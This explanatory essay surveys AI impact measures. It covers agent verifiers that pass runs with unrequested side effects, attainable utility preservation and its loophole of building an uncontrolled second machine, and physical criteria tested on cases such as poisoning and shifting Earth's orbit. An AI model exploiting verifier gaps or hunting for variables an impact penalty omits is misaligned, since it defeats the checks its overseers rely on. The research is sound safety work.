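Choosing what to track is easier for AI agents that work inside software, because every record is stored and readable. Programs called verifiers grade these agents by checking the data after a run. A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. Computer scientists call the second requirement the frame condition.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two widely used sets of tasks enforce this condition. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses the business software ServiceNow. Abrich started from a correct run of each task, made one deliberate change and executed the edited run. Before the verifier returned its result, a separate check recorded what had happened to the data.

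In AppWorld, the unrequested change was to repeat the run's last write (the last action that altered stored data). The verifiers passed 39 of 48 such runs. In 33 of these, the repeat added no further write, so Abrich did not count them as errors. The other six were real duplicates from two types of task. In one, the agent must request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. The tests match new requests to the expected amounts by recipient, so a second request to the same person merges with the first and goes unnoticed. In the other, the agent added the same song to a queue twice.

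In WorkArena, the edited runs filled in a form field that the task did not mention. A script in the web page is supposed to set a flag when this happens, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. All 36 edited runs with complete evidence passed when the verifier ran once, after submission. Another 48 planned comparisons were inconclusive. When the verifier also ran after every field, it caught all 12 extra fields filled first and the four drop-down menus filled last, but passed all eight text or reference fields filled last.

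The repairs were simple. A test that counts the new payment requests or songs rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. With the flag kept outside the web page, the WorkArena verifier rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. But each repair catches only the type of error it was written for. In one earlier run, a real agent also started playing music that nobody had asked for, and both the original and the repaired tests passed the run.

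By contrast, the verifiers rejected 252 of the 261 runs with a planted omission or wrong value. The other nine had correct results because the omitted field already had the requested value by default. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the results show that the verifiers have gaps, but not how often agents make mistakes that the verifiers miss. Agents do make similar mistakes. Of the 249 runs in AppWorld's published records that created a payment request, 29 made the same request twice, although all 29 failed the task's tests. Abrich also notes that three published training methods would give the run with the duplicate payment request the same reward as the correct run.

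Any comparison of data before and after a run also needs a list of things to ignore. Abrich's list includes identifiers, timestamps, automatically assigned numbers and display names. Two correct runs can differ in all of these, much as two samples of the same gas differ in the positions of their molecules. But here a person decided that the differences were irrelevant, and the decision did not follow from how the software behaves. A check that ignores timestamps would miss an agent that altered one to make a late payment look punctual. Abrich's own checks were narrower than a full comparison. The AppWorld check counted writes without comparing values, and the WorkArena check read only the requested fields and the extra field.

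Abrich describes several other evaluations that compare states. τ-bench compares the final database with a goal state. Agent-Diff allows only the expected differences between the states before and after a run, and EffectMatch blocks lasting changes that do not match an approved outcome. Sun altered the final data of valid runs in three sets of tasks, and the official evaluators rejected 100 of the 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all changes outside the task.

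Using a language model as the judge does not yet solve the problem. In the AgentHorizon test, even the best judge identified bad side effects in only 24% of the runs that contained them. Abrich suggests replacing the separate tests for each task with one comparison of the whole final state. The difficulty would be allowing for fields that legitimately vary and for tasks with several acceptable results.

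### Abilities instead of features

The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner and two colleagues proposed a measure with no list of world features, called attainable utility preservation. Designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which the AI does not pursue but which serve to measure its impact. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the AI could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present it, the AI maximises

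r(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where r is the reward for the task, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ has the same role as μ. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the AI could score 10 on each if it does nothing. If it breaks a vase, the score it could get on the goal of having that vase on the table falls to 0, and the penalty before multiplying by λ is 10/30, or 0.33. If it takes over a factory that doubles all three scores, the penalty is 30/30, or 1. Stirring the air changes none of the scores, so the penalty is 0. The measure counts gains as well as losses, which discourages the AI from accumulating power. Relative reachability, an earlier measure by Krakovna and colleagues, counts only losses in the AI's ability to reach particular states of the world.

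Turner argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that researchers asked how different two states of the world are, when they should have asked why people think of some events as a big deal. Being locked in a room, failing a crucial exam or losing one's sight all feel like large impacts, although few objects change. He answers that an event matters to people when it changes how well they can get what they want. This requires a physical change, but most physical changes have no such effect.

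A commenter illustrates the idea with a pile of money. Moving it from fifty steps in front of you to fifty steps behind you matters little, because you can still get it. Moving it from the Moon to Alpha Centauri also matters little to you, even though that is more than four light years, because you couldn't get it in either place.

Another commenter replied that any useful agent has an internal picture of the world that leaves out displaced air molecules, so comparing states within that picture might be good enough. This is plausible for air, but an agent's picture contains what is useful for its own task, which need not include everything people care about.

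The more serious objection is that choosing the goals brings back the original problem, because an AI can't tell how much an action affects people's ability to get what they want unless it knows what they want. One commenter feared that an AI without this knowledge would either do nothing or make many mistakes, and that an impact measure might add little if the AI had it. Another replied that a slightly wrong goal is much less dangerous in the penalty than when the AI maximises it. Turner agreed, and also said that the approach he considered most promising would not need to learn human values.

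This handles small errors in the goals well, but it doesn't help if all the goals miss the same thing. If every auxiliary goal concerns one room, the AI can poison a river outside without penalty, as long as doing so doesn't affect what it could do in the room. Overman and Bayati explain that the reason for using many goals is that an action that strongly affects many of them probably also affects what people really want. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped a varied list of features would work in much the same way.

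The two approaches come even closer together in Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Nayebi adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot observe the whole state of the world. In the one-step version, each auxiliary goal is a function uᵢ of the world's state with values between 0 and 1, such as whether the off switch works. With k goals, the penalty is

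(1/k) Σ |expected uᵢ before the action − expected uᵢ after it|.

This is again a list of world features, compared by their expected values. Nayebi states that any diverse set of goals is enough for his proofs, but designers still have no way to tell whether a given set is diverse enough to cover harms they have not thought of.

It also matters whose abilities the measure protects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. An action that leaves these unchanged may still take options away from someone else. *Low impact agency* describes a related loophole, in which the AI builds a second machine that it does not control. Because the machine's powers are not the AI's own, they may add little to its penalty. A list of world features doesn't have this loophole because it includes changes caused by either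 machine.

Overman and Bayati drop the requirement that the Qᵢ measure abilities and allow any scores, such as ratings by smaller language models, that can be compared with those of a cautious default action. They also adjust λ automatically, changing it after each step by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm that people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05, one complete failure raises λ as much as 19 harmless steps lower it. They prove that the long-run rate of harm then stays at or below α, provided that a high enough λ prevents harm. This improves on lowering μ by hand without a guarantee, but someone has to recognise harm when it occurs, and because the method learns from failures, it can't protect against a catastrophe that happens only once.

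Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, doubts that existing impact measures can work outside simple settings such as grid worlds, where an agent moves on a small board of squares. Most of them require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which is unrealistic in an open-ended world. He proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, people would allow runs of T actions once they knew that runs of T − 1 actions had very low risk. This avoids choosing features for the agent to track, but people still have to decide which changes to look for when they judge whether the shorter runs were safe.

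## Would conserved, slow or closed variables make a good impact measure?

A physical criterion could in principle replace the hand-written list of features. The AI would compare its forecasts of the world with and without its actions, but only for the variables the criterion selects. A good criterion would make the penalty close to zero for changes nobody minds and very large for disasters.

### Six test cases

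Six cases cover most of the difficulties:

- The AI warms the air in a room of 50 cubic metres by 5 °C.
- It knocks over a one-kilogram vase, which breaks.
- It causes one person's death.
- It kills everyone.
- It releases carbon monoxide, an odourless gas, into a bedroom until the gas makes up 0.4% of the air. This is enough to kill a sleeper within about half an hour.
- It nudges Earth one kilometre ahead of where it would have been on its orbit, so that the planet reaches each point a thirtieth of a second early.

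Most people would want almost no penalty for the warm room and the orbit, a small one for the vase, and a large one for the poison and the deaths.

A penalty based on conservation has to use densities, because the total energy of the world stays the same whatever the AI does. It could, for example, add up the sizes of the changes in mass, momentum and energy in every cubic metre. A slow-mode penalty compares the patterns that take longest to decay. A penalty based on relevant quantities can average the world over larger and larger blocks and count only the differences that survive. This is a loose analogy, since the renormalization group defines relevance near a fixed point and the world as a whole isn't near one. A penalty based on closure compares forecasts of closed variables. World population, for instance, is roughly closed if everyone has similar chances of dying and having children.

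Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind. *Low impact agency* discusses the orbit case for measures that track large objects. The other verdicts in the table are inferred from the definitions, and the slow-mode column assumes forecasts one year ahead.

| Case | Conserved densities | Slow modes | Relevant quantities | Closed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | small | zero | almost zero | depends on the variables chosen |
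| Broken vase | same as moving the vase | about the same as extinction | almost zero | depends on the variables chosen |
| One death | like switching off a 100-watt heater | about the same as extinction | almost zero | zero if an extra birth makes up for it |
| Extinction | less than moving Earth by a hair's breadth | large, if the model includes it | almost zero | large, if population is on the list |
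| Poison | almost zero | same as a death, if the sleeper dies | almost zero | depends on the variables chosen |
| Orbit | enormous | slightly more than extinction | largest of the six | large, if Earth's position is on the list |

### Displaced mass and Earth's orbit

The orbit argument comes from Armstrong. Suppose an AI realises that its actions have pushed Earth slightly to one side, and that within a billion years the planets will be far from where they would have been. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison, so the AI would have a reason to correct the orbits even by a method that killed everyone.

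One measure discussed in the entry *low impact* is how far atoms end up from where they would otherwise have been. All human bodies together have a mass of about 5 × 10^11 kilograms, and Earth has a mass of 6 × 10^24 kilograms. If we multiply mass by distance, carrying every human body to the opposite side of the planet counts as much as moving Earth by two thousandths of a millimetre. Moving Earth by one kilometre counts 600 million times as much.

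An AI could cause such a displacement without trying. If it launches a one-tonne probe that leaves Earth at 10 kilometres per second along the direction of the orbit, the recoil changes Earth's speed by less than 2 × 10^-18 metres per second. But this also changes the length of the year, so the displacement keeps growing and passes two thousandths of a millimetre after roughly 11,000 years.

The weak part of the original argument is its billion-year timescale. *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015) states that small differences in the orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of e about every 5 million years. Over a billion years they would grow by a factor of about 10^87, so no AI could estimate where on its orbit Earth would be. Over 11,000 years, however, chaos has little effect.

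The orbit's general shape stays predictable for much longer. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) reports 1,600 simulations of slightly different versions of the solar system over 5 billion years. Mercury sometimes collided with Venus or the Sun, but Earth's orbit stayed stable every time. Planetary orbits are therefore among the best examples of slow, well-predicted variables, but hardly anyone would care if one shifted by a kilometre.

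Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities instead of expected positions, which solves part of the problem. According to *Dynamic stability of the Solar System*, a difference of 0.95 metres in Mercury's orbit is well within present uncertainty. If Earth's position is about as uncertain, the probe's tiny effect barely changes the forecast, but a shift of a kilometre would still change it completely.

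### Heat, air currents and poison

Krakovna's greatest concern about impact measures is similar. She expects a measure that has no information about human values to respond mainly to things people don't care about, such as escaping heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. Coarse-graining removes the positions of the molecules. But heat and air currents are changes in the densities of energy and momentum, so a measure based on conserved quantities would still track them.

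It would also miss the poison, because replacing nitrogen with carbon monoxide barely changes the density of the air. The molecules of the two gases have almost the same mass. Chemical reactions also conserve the number of atoms of each element, so we could add those numbers to the list. But the carbon monoxide in the bedroom contains about 100 grams of carbon, as much as a person breathes out as carbon dioxide in less than half a day. A count of carbon atoms would be the same for either gas.

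One might instead limit the AI to what people can perceive, so that all arrangements of the air molecules look the same to it. Krakovna objects that people can't perceive some poisonous gases either.

### Extinction as a slow mode

Extinction is the best case for a physical criterion, because it moves the world into a region that it can't leave. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 1 in 10,000 per year. The variable "humans exist" then has an eigenvalue of 0.9999 per year and a relaxation time of about 10,000 years, whereas a warm room cools within hours. If we compare forecasts for a century from now, the room contributes nothing and human survival counts almost fully, without anyone having to specify that people matter.

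The measure can register human extinction only if its model includes the transition to it. A model learned from data would lack that transition, because humans have never gone extinct. Designers could add it by hand, but they would be choosing it because they care about it, since the permanent loss of an obscure species of mite has the same dynamical structure.

There is also the question of how to combine the slow modes into one number. Noé and Clementi (2015), in *Kinetic distance and kinetic maps from molecular dynamics simulation*, define a distance between two states x and x′ of a molecule. For a system in thermal equilibrium it is

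D² = Σ λᵢ² (rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x′))²,

where rᵢ is a slow mode scaled to have variance 1 and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. This is equivalent to comparing two forecasts:

D² = Σ (p(y | x) − p(y | x′))² / π(y), summed over all future states y,

where π(y) is the share of time that the system spends in y in the long run.

This works well for a protein, because the protein keeps returning to all its shapes. But if human extinction is permanent, the long-run share of time with people is zero. The formula then divides by zero whenever it compares two worlds that contain people, even if they differ only by a vase. We could use the shares in a data set instead, but *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) notes that the distance then depends on how the system was sampled.

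We can avoid this by assuming that species like ours eventually return, and that people exist for one ten-thousandth of the time in the long run. Suppose a model has two variables, whether people exist and where Earth is in its orbit, which is divided into 940 million one-kilometre segments. We also assume that both forecasts are certain. Each combination of "people exist" with one segment then has a long-run share of about 1 in 9.4 × 10^12.

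Killing everyone changes the probability of one such combination from 1 to 0, which adds 9.4 × 10^12 to D². The matching combination without people is 10,000 times as common, so it adds almost nothing. Shifting Earth by one segment changes the probabilities of two combinations that both contain people, and each adds 9.4 × 10^12. D is therefore about 1.4 times as large for the shift as for extinction.

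Once two forecasts no longer overlap, the distance between them hardly depends on how they differ. A broken vase or a single death therefore scores about as high as extinction when the forecast is for next year. Forecasting further ahead removes the vase's effect on the score, because the vase would probably have broken by then anyway. But it also removes the effect of the death, because two centuries from now everyone alive today will be dead in both forecasts.

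The result also depends on how many modes one keeps. Noé and Clementi keep all of them in principle, but allow users to drop those that contribute little. If we keep only the mode for human survival and the two smoothest modes of Earth's position, the one-kilometre shift counts about a ten-billionth as much as extinction. Dropping a protein's fast modes is fairly harmless because their eigenvalues are small. But all but the finest modes of Earth's position have eigenvalues with magnitudes close to 1, so there is no dynamical reason to keep only two.

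### Information that reaches distant places

Quantities that are relevant in the renormalization-group sense do worse at registering extinction, because the disappearance of humanity would leave the average mass and energy of Earth-sized blocks almost unchanged. But the renormalization group is only one way to define what matters at a distance. In AXRP's episode *15* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth says that natural abstractions and attainable utility preservation are "pretty directly related." He argues that most of the world is far from any given place, so most possible goals are mainly about distant things, which an agent can influence only through information that survives over that distance. Averaging over many goals should therefore pick out the same variables as asking what information survives.

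This seems to be the most direct link anyone has proposed between the two subjects, but Wentworth offers it as a remark and doesn't develop it into a measure. An example from the same interview suggests a difficulty. The host, Daniel Filan, imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agrees that different information is then available in different directions. Someone in the path of the heart-rate broadcast would easily notice a death in the house, but someone in the path of the other broadcast couldn't detect it. Without the heart-rate antenna, the death might not be visible from far away at all, though it would matter just as much. Earth's position, by contrast, affects how the other planets move whether or not anyone transmits it.

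### Interchangeable people

Closure alone doesn't define an impact penalty, because a constant and the full microstate are both closed, so someone still has to choose among the closed variables. World population seems a sensible choice and would register extinction, but a penalty based on it would make people replaceable. If an AI kills one person and brings about one extra birth, the population is unchanged and so is every forecast of it. This happens because population is closed for much the same reason as the number of molecules on the left in the Ehrenfest model, which is that the dynamics treats all the individuals alike.

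### Units and weights

Even with a good list of variables, an impact measure needs a scale for each one. If the population N is closed, so is log N, because each determines the other. Using N makes every death count equally, while using log N makes a fall from 8 billion to 4 billion count the same as a fall from two people to one. Closure doesn't determine which to use. Similarly, conservation doesn't determine how many joules of heat should count as much as moving one kilogram by a metre. The kinetic distance does supply weights, but only after someone has chosen how far ahead to look and what to use as the long-run distribution.

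A common solution is to divide each variable by its range. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), which trains agents to change some variables while leaving others alone, penalises side effects this way. If a variable runs from 0 to k, its weight is λ/k, so no single variable can add more than λ to the penalty. The paper sets λ to 10 for two of its training methods and to 2 for the third.

This is reasonable when the variables matter about equally. In the test cases, the vase is either intact or broken, so breaking it incurs the full penalty, λ. Human extinction also incurs λ, because it takes the population from one end of its range to the other. The penalty for a single death is λ divided by 8 billion. Earth's position can vary by about 300 million kilometres, so the one-kilometre shift incurs about the same penalty as 27 deaths.

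Measures based on abilities need weights too. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* writes several of them in one general form, with a weight for each goal, and notes that attainable utility preservation weights all its goals equally.

### Letting people choose the outcomes

In Shalizi and Moore's approach, the observer chooses what to predict, and the dynamics determines which other variables the prediction needs. Similarly, for an impact measure, people could name the outcomes they care about, and the AI could work out what else affects those outcomes.

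Suppose people name only one outcome in the bedroom, whether the sleeper is alive. We start with two groups of microstates, "alive" and "dead", and split any group whose members have different chances of leading to death. This separates microstates with carbon monoxide in the air from those without it, but doesn't separate them by whether the lamp is on. Microstates at 20 °C and 25 °C stay together if we ignore any slight effect on health, while those at 70 °C go in a different group. Nobody had to list gas or temperature, and each counts only as much as it changes the chance of death.

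The penalty would be the change in the forecast for the named outcomes. If people name human lives, this gives the right order for five of the six cases. The poison counts before it has hurt anyone. The orbit counts only if it shifts enough to affect people, and the vase counts only if somebody names it.

Shalizi and Moore note that there are usually many ways to complete a set of variables. In the bedroom, one could track the gas in the air or in the sleeper's blood, depending on which is easier to measure. They also warn that there may be no practical way to measure any of the missing variables. One then has to rely on the history of the original variables, which is little help if the first sign of danger is a death.

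Their construction also describes a system that follows its usual dynamics, but an AI might open a locked cabinet of poison that nobody has ever opened. Past records would give no reason to track what is inside. The splitting would have to account for every action the AI could take, including deliberate attempts to find a variable that the measure leaves out.

A method from reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, already does something similar. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes a distance between states that depends on how much their rewards differ and how much the states that follow them differ. In a standard version, the distance is

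d(s, s′) = the maximum over actions of [(1 − c) × difference in reward + c × distance between the next states],

where c is between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for every minute that the sleeper is alive and 0 afterwards. The distance between "alive in clean air" and "dead" is then 1, and turning on the lamp gives a distance of 0. If the gas kills after 30 minutes, the distance between clean and poisoned air is c^30. This is 0.74 for c = 0.99 but only 0.04 for c = 0.9. A poison that took ten years to kill would count for practically nothing with either value.

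Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the usual dependence on fixed weights and let them adapt during training. This may help an agent learn its task, but the agent can't learn from it how much people care about a death ten years from now. Researchers use bisimulation metrics to help agents ignore irrelevant details of what they observe. No one seems to have published a proposal or test that uses one as an impact measure, or that applies Shalizi and Moore's construction to measuring impact.

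*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* comes closest to the first half of the mixed method. It suggests, among other things, collecting a set of possible goals large and broad enough to include one close to each thing humans care about, then penalising the largest change in how well any of these goals is expected to be achieved. It does not use the dynamics to find further variables.

### What value learning would still have to supply

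The mixed method shortens the list of variables but still has to start from people's values. Researchers have tried two ways of learning these without asking people for a full list. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the AI asks a person which features it may change, choosing the most informative questions. It also describes a method by Shah and colleagues that infers what people care about from the present state of the world, on the assumption that people have arranged it to suit themselves. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. This inference works less well for outcomes nobody has yet had a chance to influence.

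The AI also has to learn how outcomes compare and which changes are welcome. A cure and an epidemic may change the number of deaths by the same amount in opposite directions. The meaning of an outcome can also shift as the AI's understanding of the world changes. *Low impact agency* compares this to a person who loses their religious faith and no longer sees private blasphemy as serious. An AI that replaced its concept of a living person with a more detailed one might likewise stop counting some of the deaths that people wanted it to count.

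Krakovna doubts that an impact measure can be both useful and entirely free of human values, but she thinks it only has to be easier to design than a full account of what people value. *Low impact agency* gives several reasons to expect that it will be. The measure only has to be accurate for small impacts, since the AI should avoid large ones anyway, and designers can err on the side of caution. People may also agree more about whether a change is big than about whether it is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a big change.

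The paper suggests settling disagreements by counting an action as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. This could work for a small group. With 8 billion people, almost any action would probably draw a strong objection from someone, so the AI could do very little.

The entry *low impact* suggests a less demanding use for an imperfect measure. The measure could rank side effects by size instead of penalising them, and the AI's operators could look at the largest and decide which ones matter. Badly chosen weights would then mostly waste the operators' time, as long as the operators read far enough down the list. The list would still leave out effects on any variable the measure doesn't include.
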